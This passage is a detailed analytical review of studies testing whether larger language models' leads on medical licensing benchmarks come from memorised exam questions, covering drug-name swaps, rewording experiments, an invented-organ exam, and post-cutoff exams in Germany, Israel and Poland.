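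Misleading details probably widen the larger models' lead, although most of the evidence compares stronger models with weaker ones rather than larger with smaller. When the correct answer is removed, the lead can grow, shrink or reverse, even between the same two Llama models. Memorization of the exam may contribute to some of these changes, but it can't explain why they depend so much on how an option is worded or whether the model reasons before answering.

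## Rewording questions and swapping drug names

Rewording a question or using another name for the same drug should not change the medicine being tested or the correct answer, whereas removing the right answer or adding misleading information can make a question harder as well as less familiar. If a model scores lower after a question is reworded or a drug name is swapped, it may have been relying on the exact text. But these small edits also leave intact much of what a model could have memorised.

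### Generic names replaced by brand names

Most drugs have a generic name, such as ibuprofen, and at least one brand name, such as Advil. Exam questions overwhelmingly use generic names. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the generic names in MedQA and MedMCQA with brand names and tested 23 models on both versions.

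They started with 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names from RxNorm, a catalogue kept by the US National Library of Medicine, and removed names that are also ordinary words, such as "today". Their first automatic replacement produced many faulty questions. For example, it changed only half of a combination drug, and it used the brand name of a skin product for some drugs given by drip. The team then narrowed the list with the help of language models, and a physician chose one brand for each remaining drug, which left 525 pairs of generic and brand names. Two physicians read the new questions and removed any that had become ambiguous or inconsistent, leaving 378 from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA. The team has not released these questions, to keep them out of training data.

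Suppose a question describes a man with high blood pressure who has had a dry cough since he started taking lisinopril, and the candidate must choose a replacement from enalapril, captopril, ramipril and losartan. Lisinopril and the first three options are all ACE inhibitors, a class of drugs that often causes a cough, so the answer is losartan. Swapping generic names for brand names changes lisinopril to Zestril and the options to Vasotec, Capoten, Altace and Cozaar. A model that had memorised the word "losartan" can't find it among the options, but it can still get the right answer from memory if it can match Cozaar to losartan.

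### Whether larger models lost more

Swapping drug names lowered accuracy by about 4 points on average. Gallifant and colleagues report that larger open models were more sensitive to the swap and suggest that their scores may reflect memorisation rather than reasoning. If larger models had memorised more, the swap should lower their scores more and narrow the gap between larger and smaller models. Published scores allow this comparison for four pairs of models. Each cell gives the smaller model's score first, and the gaps are calculated from the scores.

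| Smaller and larger model | MedQA, original (%) | MedQA, swapped (%) | Size gap | MedMCQA, original (%) | MedMCQA, swapped (%) | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 70B | 37.3, 55.0 | 34.4, 52.6 | 17.7 → 18.3 | 34.2, 52.3 | 33.9, 46.0 | 18.1 → 12.1 |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 60.8, 75.1 | 55.0, 72.8 | 14.3 → 17.7 | 59.2, 78.2 | 52.9, 66.7 | 19.0 → 13.8 |
| Qwen 2, 7B and 72B | 59.0, 75.4 | 53.7, 74.1 | 16.4 → 20.4 | 63.5, 77.9 | 55.2, 71.6 | 14.4 → 16.4 |
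| Mixtral, 47B (13B active) and 141B (39B active) | 62.4, 71.4 | 60.1, 67.5 | 9.0 → 7.4 | 64.9, 70.4 | 55.5, 61.8 | 5.5 → 6.3 |

On MedQA, the larger model lost less than the smaller one in three of the four pairs. On MedMCQA, it lost more in both Llama pairs and less in the other two. Across both exams and all four pairs, the gap between the larger and smaller models averaged 14.3 points before the swap and 14.0 after it.

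The narrower Llama gaps on MedMCQA are the best evidence here that larger models had memorised more. The odds ratios also fell, from 2.5 to 1.8 for Llama 3 and from 2.1 to 1.7 for Llama 2. But the samples are so small that if the swap changed about 15% of each model's answers from right to wrong or the reverse, chance alone could move a gap by nearly 6 points. Llama 2 7B's score also had little room to fall, because it was only 9 points above guessing. When smaller models start near the guessing level, larger models appear to lose more even if memorisation plays no part.

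The commercial models' scores can't help answer the question because some of them are implausible. GPT-3.5 scored 96.3% on the original MedQA questions, ahead of GPT-4o at 90.2%. Nori and colleagues had measured GPT-3.5 at below 60% on official USMLE practice material. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google's smaller model, also beat Gemini 1.5 Pro by more than 8 points. The team probably made an error in running these models or marking their answers.

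A stronger hint of contamination comes from medical versions of Llama 3 that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard. One 8B version averaged 85% on the original questions, against 77% for the ordinary 70B model. After the drug-name swap, both scored 70%. The small model had lost 15 points, about twice as many as the ordinary 8B model. Its developers may have trained it on test questions or very similar ones. If so, contamination had raised the smaller model's score relative to the larger model's. The medical training still helped, because the small model led the ordinary 8B model by 17 points after the swap.

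### Knowing a brand name and being able to use it

A model would also lose points if it didn't know the brand names. Gallifant and colleagues tested this by having models match the brand and generic names of the swapped drugs in multiple-choice questions. The larger open models got more than 97% right, so their mistakes on the exam questions were not due to the names being completely unfamiliar. Smaller models did worse on the matching test, which could explain some of the points they lost on the exam.

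However, matching two drug names is easier than using one of them to solve a clinical problem. In Dolma, an open collection of training text, the median generic name appears 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. A model is therefore trained on far more text about the side effects of lisinopril than about those of Zestril. To answer the swapped question, it may have to convert the brand name to the generic one before recalling the relevant fact. The standard test software usually takes the option to which an open model assigns the highest probability, so the model cannot write out this extra step.

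The swap also removes a clue to a drug's class, the ending of its generic name. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports little sign of drug-specific knowledge in Olmo 3, Ai2's family of models, for 51% to 59% of the drugs tested. For another 12% to 18%, the model appeared to rely on part of the name, such as the ending "-pril" or "-olol". In the invented question, the drug that caused the cough and three of the options all end in "-pril", so a candidate could pick losartan as the exception without knowing anything else about the drugs. The brand names Zestril, Vasotec, Capoten, Altace and Cozaar don't share an ending, so a model that relied on endings would lose points even on a question it had never seen.

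Weak knowledge of brand names should hurt smaller models most and widen the gap, as happened in three of the four pairs on MedQA. Greater memorisation by larger models should narrow it, as happened in the Llama pairs on MedMCQA. Both could contribute, but neither explains all the results. The study didn't include newly written questions. Swapping the names in such questions would help to separate the two explanations, because any drop in scores couldn't come from memory of the exam.

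No known study has repeated the swap on MedQA or MedMCQA with newer pairs of models. The closest is *TxAgent* (2025), which describes a system that can consult drug-information tools as it works. On a separate set of drug questions, the system scored 93.6% with brand names and 93.7% with generic names. This is consistent with brand names causing errors mainly when a model has to rely on its own recall, but the test used different questions and can't show how much memory contributes to exam scores. Llama 3.1 70B, an ordinary model, had much more difficulty when descriptions replaced the drug names, identifying the drug and then answering correctly only 20.1% of the time.

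### Searching Dolma for the exam questions

Gallifant and colleagues also looked for the exam questions in Dolma, which contains about 3 trillion tokens. They searched for matching runs of eight words and reported that 99.2% of MedQA's test questions and 34.1% of MedMCQA's validation and test questions were contaminated. The MedQA figure is over 100 times the 0.9% that Google found in Med-PaLM 2's training data, but Google required much longer matches.

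Much of this difference probably comes from the short runs. The stock phrase "which of the following is the most likely" is eight words long and appears in many exam questions. The paper doesn't specify how many runs had to match. If one was enough, an ordinary MedQA case of 117 words had 110 chances to match, while a MedMCQA question of 14 words had only seven. In that case, question length and stock phrases could produce most of the contrast between the two exams.

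Stock phrases can't fully explain the results, because the search flagged 86.9% of MedQA's training questions and 99.2% of its test questions. Jin and colleagues had split the questions at random, so common phrases should match equally often in each part. Perhaps copies of the test questions circulate more widely, or perhaps the team searched the parts in different ways.

Question length is a simpler explanation than contamination for why scores fell more on MedMCQA than on MedQA. A MedMCQA question may give little information besides the drug's name, whereas a MedQA case also gives symptoms, history and test results. The team suggests that contamination explains the difference, but by their own count MedQA was much more contaminated, so its scores should have fallen more.

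They also tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained only on Dolma. Its score didn't drop on MedQA and fell 3 points, or about ten questions, on MedMCQA. Its original MedQA score was just 31.2%, so if Dolma contained nearly all of the test questions, training on them had helped very little.

### Same patient, different words

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, reworded whole patient cases, whereas swapping in brand names changes only one or two words at a time. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite 100 MedQA questions in ten ways each, for example by expanding abbreviations, reordering clauses or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Other language models checked that each version and the original implied each other. A clinician then reviewed the versions that passed, and 883 of the 1,000 remained. The answer options and their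 order stayed the same.

The team tested 16 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and measured instability in three ways. The first is the share of rewordings that changed a model's answer, whether or not the answer was right. The second is the average change in the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave its chosen option. The third is the share of questions for which at least one rewording changed the answer from right to wrong or the reverse. The table gives the first and third measures for two general-purpose model families.

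| Model | Accuracy on original cases (%) | Rewordings that changed the answer (%) | Cases answered both rightly and wrongly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 29 | 11 | 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40 | 17 | 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49 | 7 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54 | 13 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 12 | 26 |

Alkaeed and colleagues conclude that smaller models are generally more sensitive to wording but that size alone doesn't guarantee stability. The claim about smaller models is doubtful on MedQA, where the 1.5B Qwen model had the fewest cases with mixed results of all 16 models, probably because it was wrong on most cases however they were worded. The 7B model's 18% is also uncertain, because the main tests used compressed versions of the models and the figure was 25% at full precision. Average confidence moved by only 4 to 9 percentage points across all 16 models, with no clear relation to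 size.

The third measure, like the all-seven score in *ReMedQA*, makes models look less reliable than a single rewording would, because one changed result among about nine rewordings counts against the model. The paper doesn't list accuracy on the reworded cases, so it doesn't show the score gap between larger and smaller models with contamination controlled. The largest models it tested would also count as small in most other comparisons.

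The rewordings that caused the most trouble were changing how the final question was framed and replacing clinical language with everyday words. The second resembles the brand-name swap. A model may have learned most of its medicine in professional vocabulary and apply it less reliably when a patient has "a heart attack" instead of "a myocardial infarction". This would lower its score even if it had not memorized the exam.

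### Rewording results outside the medical exams

A few studies of other kinds of questions partly make up for the missing scores. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on reworded mathematics and general-knowledge questions, including six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. With rewording, the largest Qwen3 model's lead over the smallest went from 31.5 to 30.6 points on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and from 44.8 to 40.0 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The averages for reworded questions include the original wording, which slightly dilutes any effect, but the larger model clearly kept most of its lead.

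Nearly every model lost 4 to 6 points on GSM8K, whatever its size. Faulty rewordings may have caused some of this loss, since human reviewers agreed that two versions asked the same thing in only 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. When Faghih and colleagues took each model's most common answer across the versions, the Qwen3 models lost no more than 2.3 points. But for some models, more than a fifth of the questions in a dataset still went from right to wrong or the reverse.

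Rewording can also raise or lower scores on medical text. In *BioPulse-QA* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B's score on questions about clinical guidelines fell from 0.84 to 0.77 after rewording, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 0.65 to 0.80. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well an answer overlaps with a reference answer. Losing access to a memorised text can't raise a score, so the wording itself must affect scores, and its effect can be as large as the drops researchers attribute to memory.

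*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports that accuracy fell by an average of 7 points across six models when MMLU questions described what they were about indirectly instead of naming it. The reworded questions came from six MMLU subjects, none of them medical, so the result isn't evidence about medicine. The closest subject was high school biology, where average accuracy fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. Those averages are consistent with a set of 16 questions, which would mean eight fewer correct answers out of 96 across the six models.

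The study did include medical subjects in two other experiments. In one, models filled in hidden words and answer options, but the paper gives those results only for broad groups of subjects. The other searched the web for questions and flagged those where enough of the wording and the correct answer appeared in the results. It flagged five of nine anatomy questions and three of nine medical genetics questions. The flagged questions are easy to find online, but the rates are very rough with only nine questions per subject, and the study didn't test whether models did worse when the same questions were reworded.

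### How much memory survives a rewording

Rewording works best against a model that has memorised a question's exact wording, and less well if the model has learned to connect a particular patient with a particular answer. For the young man with painful urination, "dysuria" could become "burning when he pees", and his "negative" urine culture could become one that "shows no growth". He would still be 27, have diabetes and a mother with arthritis, and have had unprotected sex while travelling. A model that had linked this combination of details to "chlamydia" could give that answer to either version.

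The rules that keep a rewording accurate also preserve details that could help a model recognize the question. Alkaeed and colleagues told GPT-4o mini not to change any number, symptom, drug or dose, because doing so might change the diagnosis. But a patient's exact age and test results also distinguish one exam case from another. Since the answer options stay in place too, a model could still use a memory of the answer's letter, its text or the whole case.

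Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models on test questions support this concern. Sun and colleagues tested 20 alterations to questions, 11 of which were single changes meant to preserve the meaning, including synonyms, new sentence structures and translation into Chinese or French. None of the 20 significantly reduced the effect of contamination on all five benchmarks. *LogitTrace* (2025) also cites findings that contamination can affect results after rephrasing or translation. The paraphrase experiment in *Hubble* suggested the opposite, but only with models too weak to do well on MMLU.

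*Excess Separability* (2026) describes work by Magar and Schwartz, who found that a model can memorise a test item without exploiting it, meaning that the stored item doesn't change the model's answer. A stable score after rewording could therefore mean that the model relied on medical knowledge, that its memory of the item survived the change, or that it had memorised the item but never used that memory.

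Larger models might store exam cases in a form that depends less on exact wording. Rewording the questions would then make memorization less useful to smaller models than to larger ones, and the score gap between them could widen even though memorization still contributed to it. None of the medical rewording studies can rule this out, because none compared models known to have been trained on the original questions with otherwise identical models that had not been.

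## New exams and an invented organ

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended, whereas it may remember the original of a reworded one. As with GSM1k, though, a lower score on new questions is evidence of memorisation only if they are as hard as the old ones. One research team went further and invented the medical facts as well as the questions.

### An exam on the Glianorex

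Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tested models on the Glianorex, a gland that does not exist. A physician made up its history, anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this outline into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option exam questions from its sections. The same two models translated the resulting 488 questions into French.

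The 14 models in the main test had never seen the textbooks, yet averaged 65.7% in English and 61.8% in French. Two physicians who had passed at least one part of the USMLE in the previous five years each scored 27% on 100 of the English questions, about what guessing would give, and both reported that they had mostly guessed. A model that either works out an answer or guesses blindly would need to work out 54% of the answers to score 65.7%.

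In one question, for example, a 45-year-old man who works night shifts, exercises little, eats badly and drinks alcohol has mood swings and tremors. The correct option recommends a supplement, an exercise plan, giving up alcohol, adjusting his body clock and managing stress. Two of the other options propose surgery and a "Neurexin transplantation". A candidate who knows nothing about the Glianorex can pick the correct option because it fits the patient's problems best.

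Griot and colleagues read some of the reasoning that a later model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote for these questions. The model sometimes invented facts about the gland, and sometimes chose an option because specific answers tend to be right in exams. It scored 70.1% when shown the full question and 46.5% when shown only the options, so nearly half of its advantage over guessing came from the options alone. Reasoning step by step raised its score by only 0.2 points.

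These scores therefore mostly measure the use of shortcuts, although DeepSeek-V3 sometimes applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to the invented ones, which occasionally led it to the right answer. The questions may also contain more cues than a real exam, because language models wrote them and no exam board edited them. Models' familiarity with their own style does not fully explain the scores, since GPT-4 Turbo scored 65% on the English questions it had written and 69% on Claude's.

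### Model size and the invented organ

The study includes four pairs of models, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same developer. The scores below combine both writers' questions. Griot and colleagues published them as whole percentages, so the gaps could be off by up to one percentage point.

| Smaller and larger model | English (%) | Size gap | French (%) | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
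| Qwen 1.5, 7B and 110B | 60.6, 72.5 | 11.9 | 55.3, 67.0 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 64.5, 66.5 | 2.0 | 59.9, 66.8 | 6.9 |
| Yi 1.5, 9B and 34B | 68.1, 68.2 | 0.1 | 62.0, 62.4 | 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral 47B (13B active) | 56.7, 65.2 | 8.5 | 53.2, 58.5 | 5.3 |

The average gap is about 6 points in both languages. Larger models can therefore score higher on a medical exam without knowing more of the relevant medicine or remembering any of the questions. But the effect is inconsistent, and only the Qwen gap was statistically significant in the researchers' tests. The two Llama models were only 2 points apart in English, compared with 14 points on the MedQA questions in Gallifant and colleagues' drug-name study. If shortcuts help about as much on MedQA as they do here, they explain little of that 14-point gap.

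Training on exam questions affected scores about as much as model size did. Two medical versions of Mistral 7B, both trained partly or wholly on multiple-choice questions, scored 5 to 6 points higher in English than the original model. Griot and colleagues report that this improvement did not carry over to French, but their results support this for only one of the models, Meerkat, which scored about 4 points lower than the original in French. The Internist.ai model scored about 7 points higher.

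Models that did better on MedQA also tended to do better on the Glianorex questions, with a correlation of about 0.77. Griot and colleagues suggest that progress on medical benchmarks may partly reflect better pattern recognition. That is plausible, but the correlation would also appear if better models read complicated questions more accurately. The Glianorex questions are now public, so future models may have been trained on them.

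### German exams before and after a training cutoff

Real exams bring medical knowledge back into the comparison. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) used 7,485 questions obtained directly from the institute that sets the exams. The questions came from 24 exams held between 2019 and 2024, half taken after the second year of medical school (M1) and half after the fifth (M2). They are not openly available on the web, but commercial revision services reproduce them under licence for paying subscribers, so some could have reached training data through students' notes.

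The 13 models included the 20B and 120B versions of gpt-oss, both with a training cutoff of June 2024. The researchers could therefore compare these two models' scores on the spring 2024 exams, held before the cutoff, with their scores on the autumn exams, held in October. They used only questions that didn't depend on images, about 270 per exam. The table gives the overall scores and the change from spring to autumn. The changes in the gap between the two models are calculated from the published changes for each model.

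| | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B, all sittings (%) | 94.2 | 89.6 |
| gpt-oss 120B, all sittings (%) | 97.3 | 93.7 |
| Size gap, all sittings | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Change from spring to autumn 2024, 20B | −0.22 | −1.03 |
| Change from spring to autumn 2024, 120B | −0.14 | −3.35 |
| Change in the size gap | +0.08 | −2.32 |

If the larger model had led because it remembered more of the older questions, its lead should have shrunk in autumn. It shrank by 2.3 points on M2 but did not change on M1. The interval around the 120B model's change on M2 runs from −7.24 to +0.14, so it only just includes zero, although Cirkel and colleagues write that the intervals around all the models' changes comfortably include zero.

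Scores probably fell on M2 because it was harder. They also fell by 3.8 points for GPT-5.4, 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose training cutoffs came after both exams, so these models could have seen either one. The 120B model's fall was similar. The smaller model fell by only 1 point, but with so few questions, that difference could easily be chance.

The test is too small to support firm conclusions about the size gap. Averaged over M1 and M2, the gap shrank by 1.1 points, with a margin of error of roughly ±4 points if the two models' sampling errors are independent. The margin is probably somewhat smaller, because both models answered the same questions. Still, the whole gap is only 3 to 4 points, so the result is consistent with either no change or the lead disappearing after the cutoff.

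The researchers also checked whether models did better on older exams, which have had longer to spread online, and found no consistent trend. The 20B model tended to do slightly better on newer M1 exams and the 120B model on newer M2 exams, whereas contamination would favor older exams. But with only 12 exams of each kind, both correlations (0.36 and 0.32) could easily be due to chance.

The overall scores may be more informative than the date comparison. The 120B model still led on thousands of questions that are much harder to find online than MedQA's. The gap in points is small because both models are near the maximum score, but the odds ratio is 2.2 on M1 and 1.7 on M2, compared with about 1.5 on the original public questions in *ReMedQA*. However, a larger model may also be better at German, which would widen its lead for reasons unrelated to medicine.

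Size mattered less between models from different developers. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters but no reasoning mode, scored 94.5% on M1, almost the same as gpt-oss 20B. Both did far better than the average student, who scored 71.2%.

### The 655-question exam from Israel

*The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, 2026) reports a much larger drop. MedGemma 27B scored 80.1% on MIRAGE, a collection of 7,663 public biomedical questions, and at most 60.3% on a 655-question exam. The 20-point difference could be because the model had already seen the public questions.

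But other researchers had already published the exam, a set of Israeli specialist board questions from 2022, together with the scores of 849 physicians. The exam took place about two years before August 2024, which Cirkel and colleagues list as the cutoff for Gemma 3, the model on which MedGemma is built. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula chose the exam because recent questions from outside the United States, first used in a non-English setting, seemed less likely to be in training data, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out contamination.

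The researchers tested three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of MedGemma with several kinds of prompt. In the simplest, the model answered directly. In the most demanding, they kept asking it to continue reflecting until it had written roughly 1,000 words.

| | MIRAGE, direct (%) | Exam, direct (%) | MIRAGE, long reasoning (%) | Exam, long reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 34.6 | 28.4 | 46.2 | 39.5 |
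| Gemma 3 4B | 44.1 | 35.7 | 49.1 | 50.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.3 | 48.1 | 66.8 | 51.0 |
| Size gap, 4B to 27B | 11.2 | 12.4 | 17.7 | 0.8 |
| MedGemma 4B | 47.2 | 37.3 | 50.6 | 43.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 59.9 | 48.1 | 80.1 | 60.3 |
| Size gap, 4B to 27B | 12.7 | 10.8 | 29.5 | 17.1 |

When the models answered directly, the gap was almost the same on both sets of questions. The three Gemma models lost similar amounts, between 6 and 8 points, as we would expect if the Israeli exam is simply harder. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula also think it is harder. The physicians' median scores ranged from 70% to 80% depending on the specialty, so the exam was not easy for people either. The gap also changed little when models reasoned step by step once, going from 18.2 to 19.6 points for Gemma and from 15.1 to 17.6 for MedGemma, well within sampling error.

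With long reasoning, the gap shrank by 17 points for Gemma, and the odds ratio fell from 2.1 to 1.0. For MedGemma, the gap shrank by 12 points, and the odds ratio fell from 3.9 to 2.0. These drops alone don't show that much of the larger models' lead came from memorised answers. Such a lead should also have shrunk when the models answered directly, because a prompt doesn't change what a model has stored. Long reasoning could help a larger model retrieve something it can't recall immediately, but the experiment provides no direct evidence of this.

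The Gemma result is also strange because much of the narrowing came from the 4B model's unusually large improvement on the exam, which the loss of memorised answers can't explain. Long reasoning raised that model's score over direct answering by 14.5 points on the exam but only 5.0 on MIRAGE. The 27B model gained 2.9 points on the exam and 11.5 on MIRAGE.

MedGemma has another advantage on MIRAGE. Test questions from MedQA and MedMCQA make up 71% of the collection, and Google trained MedGemma on other questions from both datasets. That training is less applicable to the Israeli exam, which could explain part of MedGemma 27B's 20-point difference between the two tests, along with difficulty and any contamination.

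### Recent specialist exams in Poland

*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) used newer questions from Polish specialist exams held between 2023 and 2026, which the exam board publishes on its website after each sitting. On 376 questions without images, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 52.4% and the 397B version, which has 17 billion active parameters, scored 68.9%. Human candidates averaged 69.8%. The larger model led the smaller one by 16.5 points on these questions and by 21.8 points on 252 questions with images.

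That gap is much wider than the one on MedQA, where Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B came within 3 points of the larger Qwen 3.7 Plus in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests. Contamination could have inflated the small model's MedQA score and hidden a real difference in ability. But the Polish questions cover specialist medicine, so the larger model may have done better because it knows more rare facts or more Polish. The two comparisons also use different larger models.

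Pokrywka and colleagues pooled all the sittings, so their scores don't show whether the gap changes after a model's cutoff. To look for contamination, they asked models to pick out a question's original wording from paraphrases. The estimated minimum contamination on the questions without images ranged from almost zero for Gemma 4 31B to 17% for GPT-5.4 nano. The researchers call this negligible, which seems generous for the higher figures. They also tested only one model from each family, so the results can't show whether larger models had memorised more.

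### Benchmarks with regularly updated questions

Some benchmarks keep adding questions so that part of the test is always newer than a model's training data. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from four online medical communities in English and Chinese. At the time of the study, it had 2,756 cases, all posted in 2023 or later. Models write free-text advice instead of choosing an option. GPT-4.1 then grades the advice against criteria drawn from a verified physician's reply, adding points for meeting good criteria and deducting points for harmful or wrong advice.

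Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases posted after their training cutoff than on the full set. The researchers used a model's release date when its developer had not disclosed a cutoff. They interpret the declines as confirmation of widespread contamination risk. However, the models' newer cases overlap heavily, so the 32 declines are not independent evidence. If those cases happened to be harder, most models would score lower on them whether or not they had memorised anything.

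The full set also includes the newer cases, so the comparison understates any difference between old and new. Yan and colleagues report exact scores for six models on cases from January 2026, and also test the models with access to retrieved medical texts.

| Model | Full set (%) | January 2026 (%) | January 2026 with retrieved texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
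| Baichuan M3 | 25.6 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 25.0 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.5 | 8.7 | 15.5 |

GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss 120B are the only two models in the table from the same developer, OpenAI, which has not published the size of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's lead over gpt-oss 120B hardly changed, from 14.2 points on the full set to 13.6 on the January cases. Qwen3 14B, the smallest model in the table with a published size, lost the most points, and gpt-oss 120B's lead over it grew from 9.6 to 14.6 points. These results don't support the idea that larger models depend more on having seen the cases, although gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 14B also differ in developer and training.

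With retrieved texts, Qwen3 14B scored as well on the January cases as it had on the full set. Yan and colleagues conclude that models fail on new cases partly because they lack knowledge, not because they can't reason. If so, the decline may have little to do with whether models had memorised the cases. But the team tried retrieval only on the January cases, and it might have raised scores on older ones just as much. The grading is also uncertain, because the grades on 50 cases had a correlation of only 0.54 with those of two physicians.

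In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use multiple-choice questions instead and plan to replace them all twice a year. OpenAI's o3 writes the questions from recent case reports in medical journals, and physicians then check them. Each case becomes a series of questions, with ten options each, that follows the patient from first visit to later treatment. The first edition has 6,605 questions about 1,407 cases. A model gets credit for a case only if it answers every question about it correctly, and the best model did so for 35.7% of cases.

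In a pilot study, the researchers made 200 question sets for each half-year from early 2023 to early 2025. GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on cases published before its cutoff and nearly 10 points lower on later ones. The design controls difficulty better than most comparisons by date because the same program wrote the questions for every period. The questions were new, so GPT-5 could have memorised only the published case reports, including the diagnoses.

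The drop is smaller and less certain than it looks. Cases average 4.7 questions, so if answers are independent, a fall from 45% to 35% in cases answered entirely correctly corresponds to a fall from about 84% to 80% in individual questions answered correctly. Sampling error alone could produce a difference of almost 10 points between two sets of 200 cases, and comparing the later cases with the best earlier score exaggerates the decline. Physicians did not check the pilot questions. The pilot also can't show how the drop varies with model size, because it included only proprietary models.

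Wang and colleagues argue that their main results challenge the belief that scaling or newer releases alone improve clinical reasoning. GLM-4V-9B, a small open model, beat GPT-4o. But their other examples, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet beating Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compare older models with newer ones instead of smaller with larger.

They also report scores for nine models on cases from July and August 2025, to check that the benchmark remains stable. Compared with the first half of the year, every model scored 1.3 or 1.4 points higher in July and 1.2 to 1.4 points lower in August. This was true of both GPT-5, which scored about 35%, and a 7B medical model, which scored about 9%. Changes in score between different sets of cases should vary much more from model to model, so these figures are too regular to be evidence that the gaps between models stay the same on new questions.
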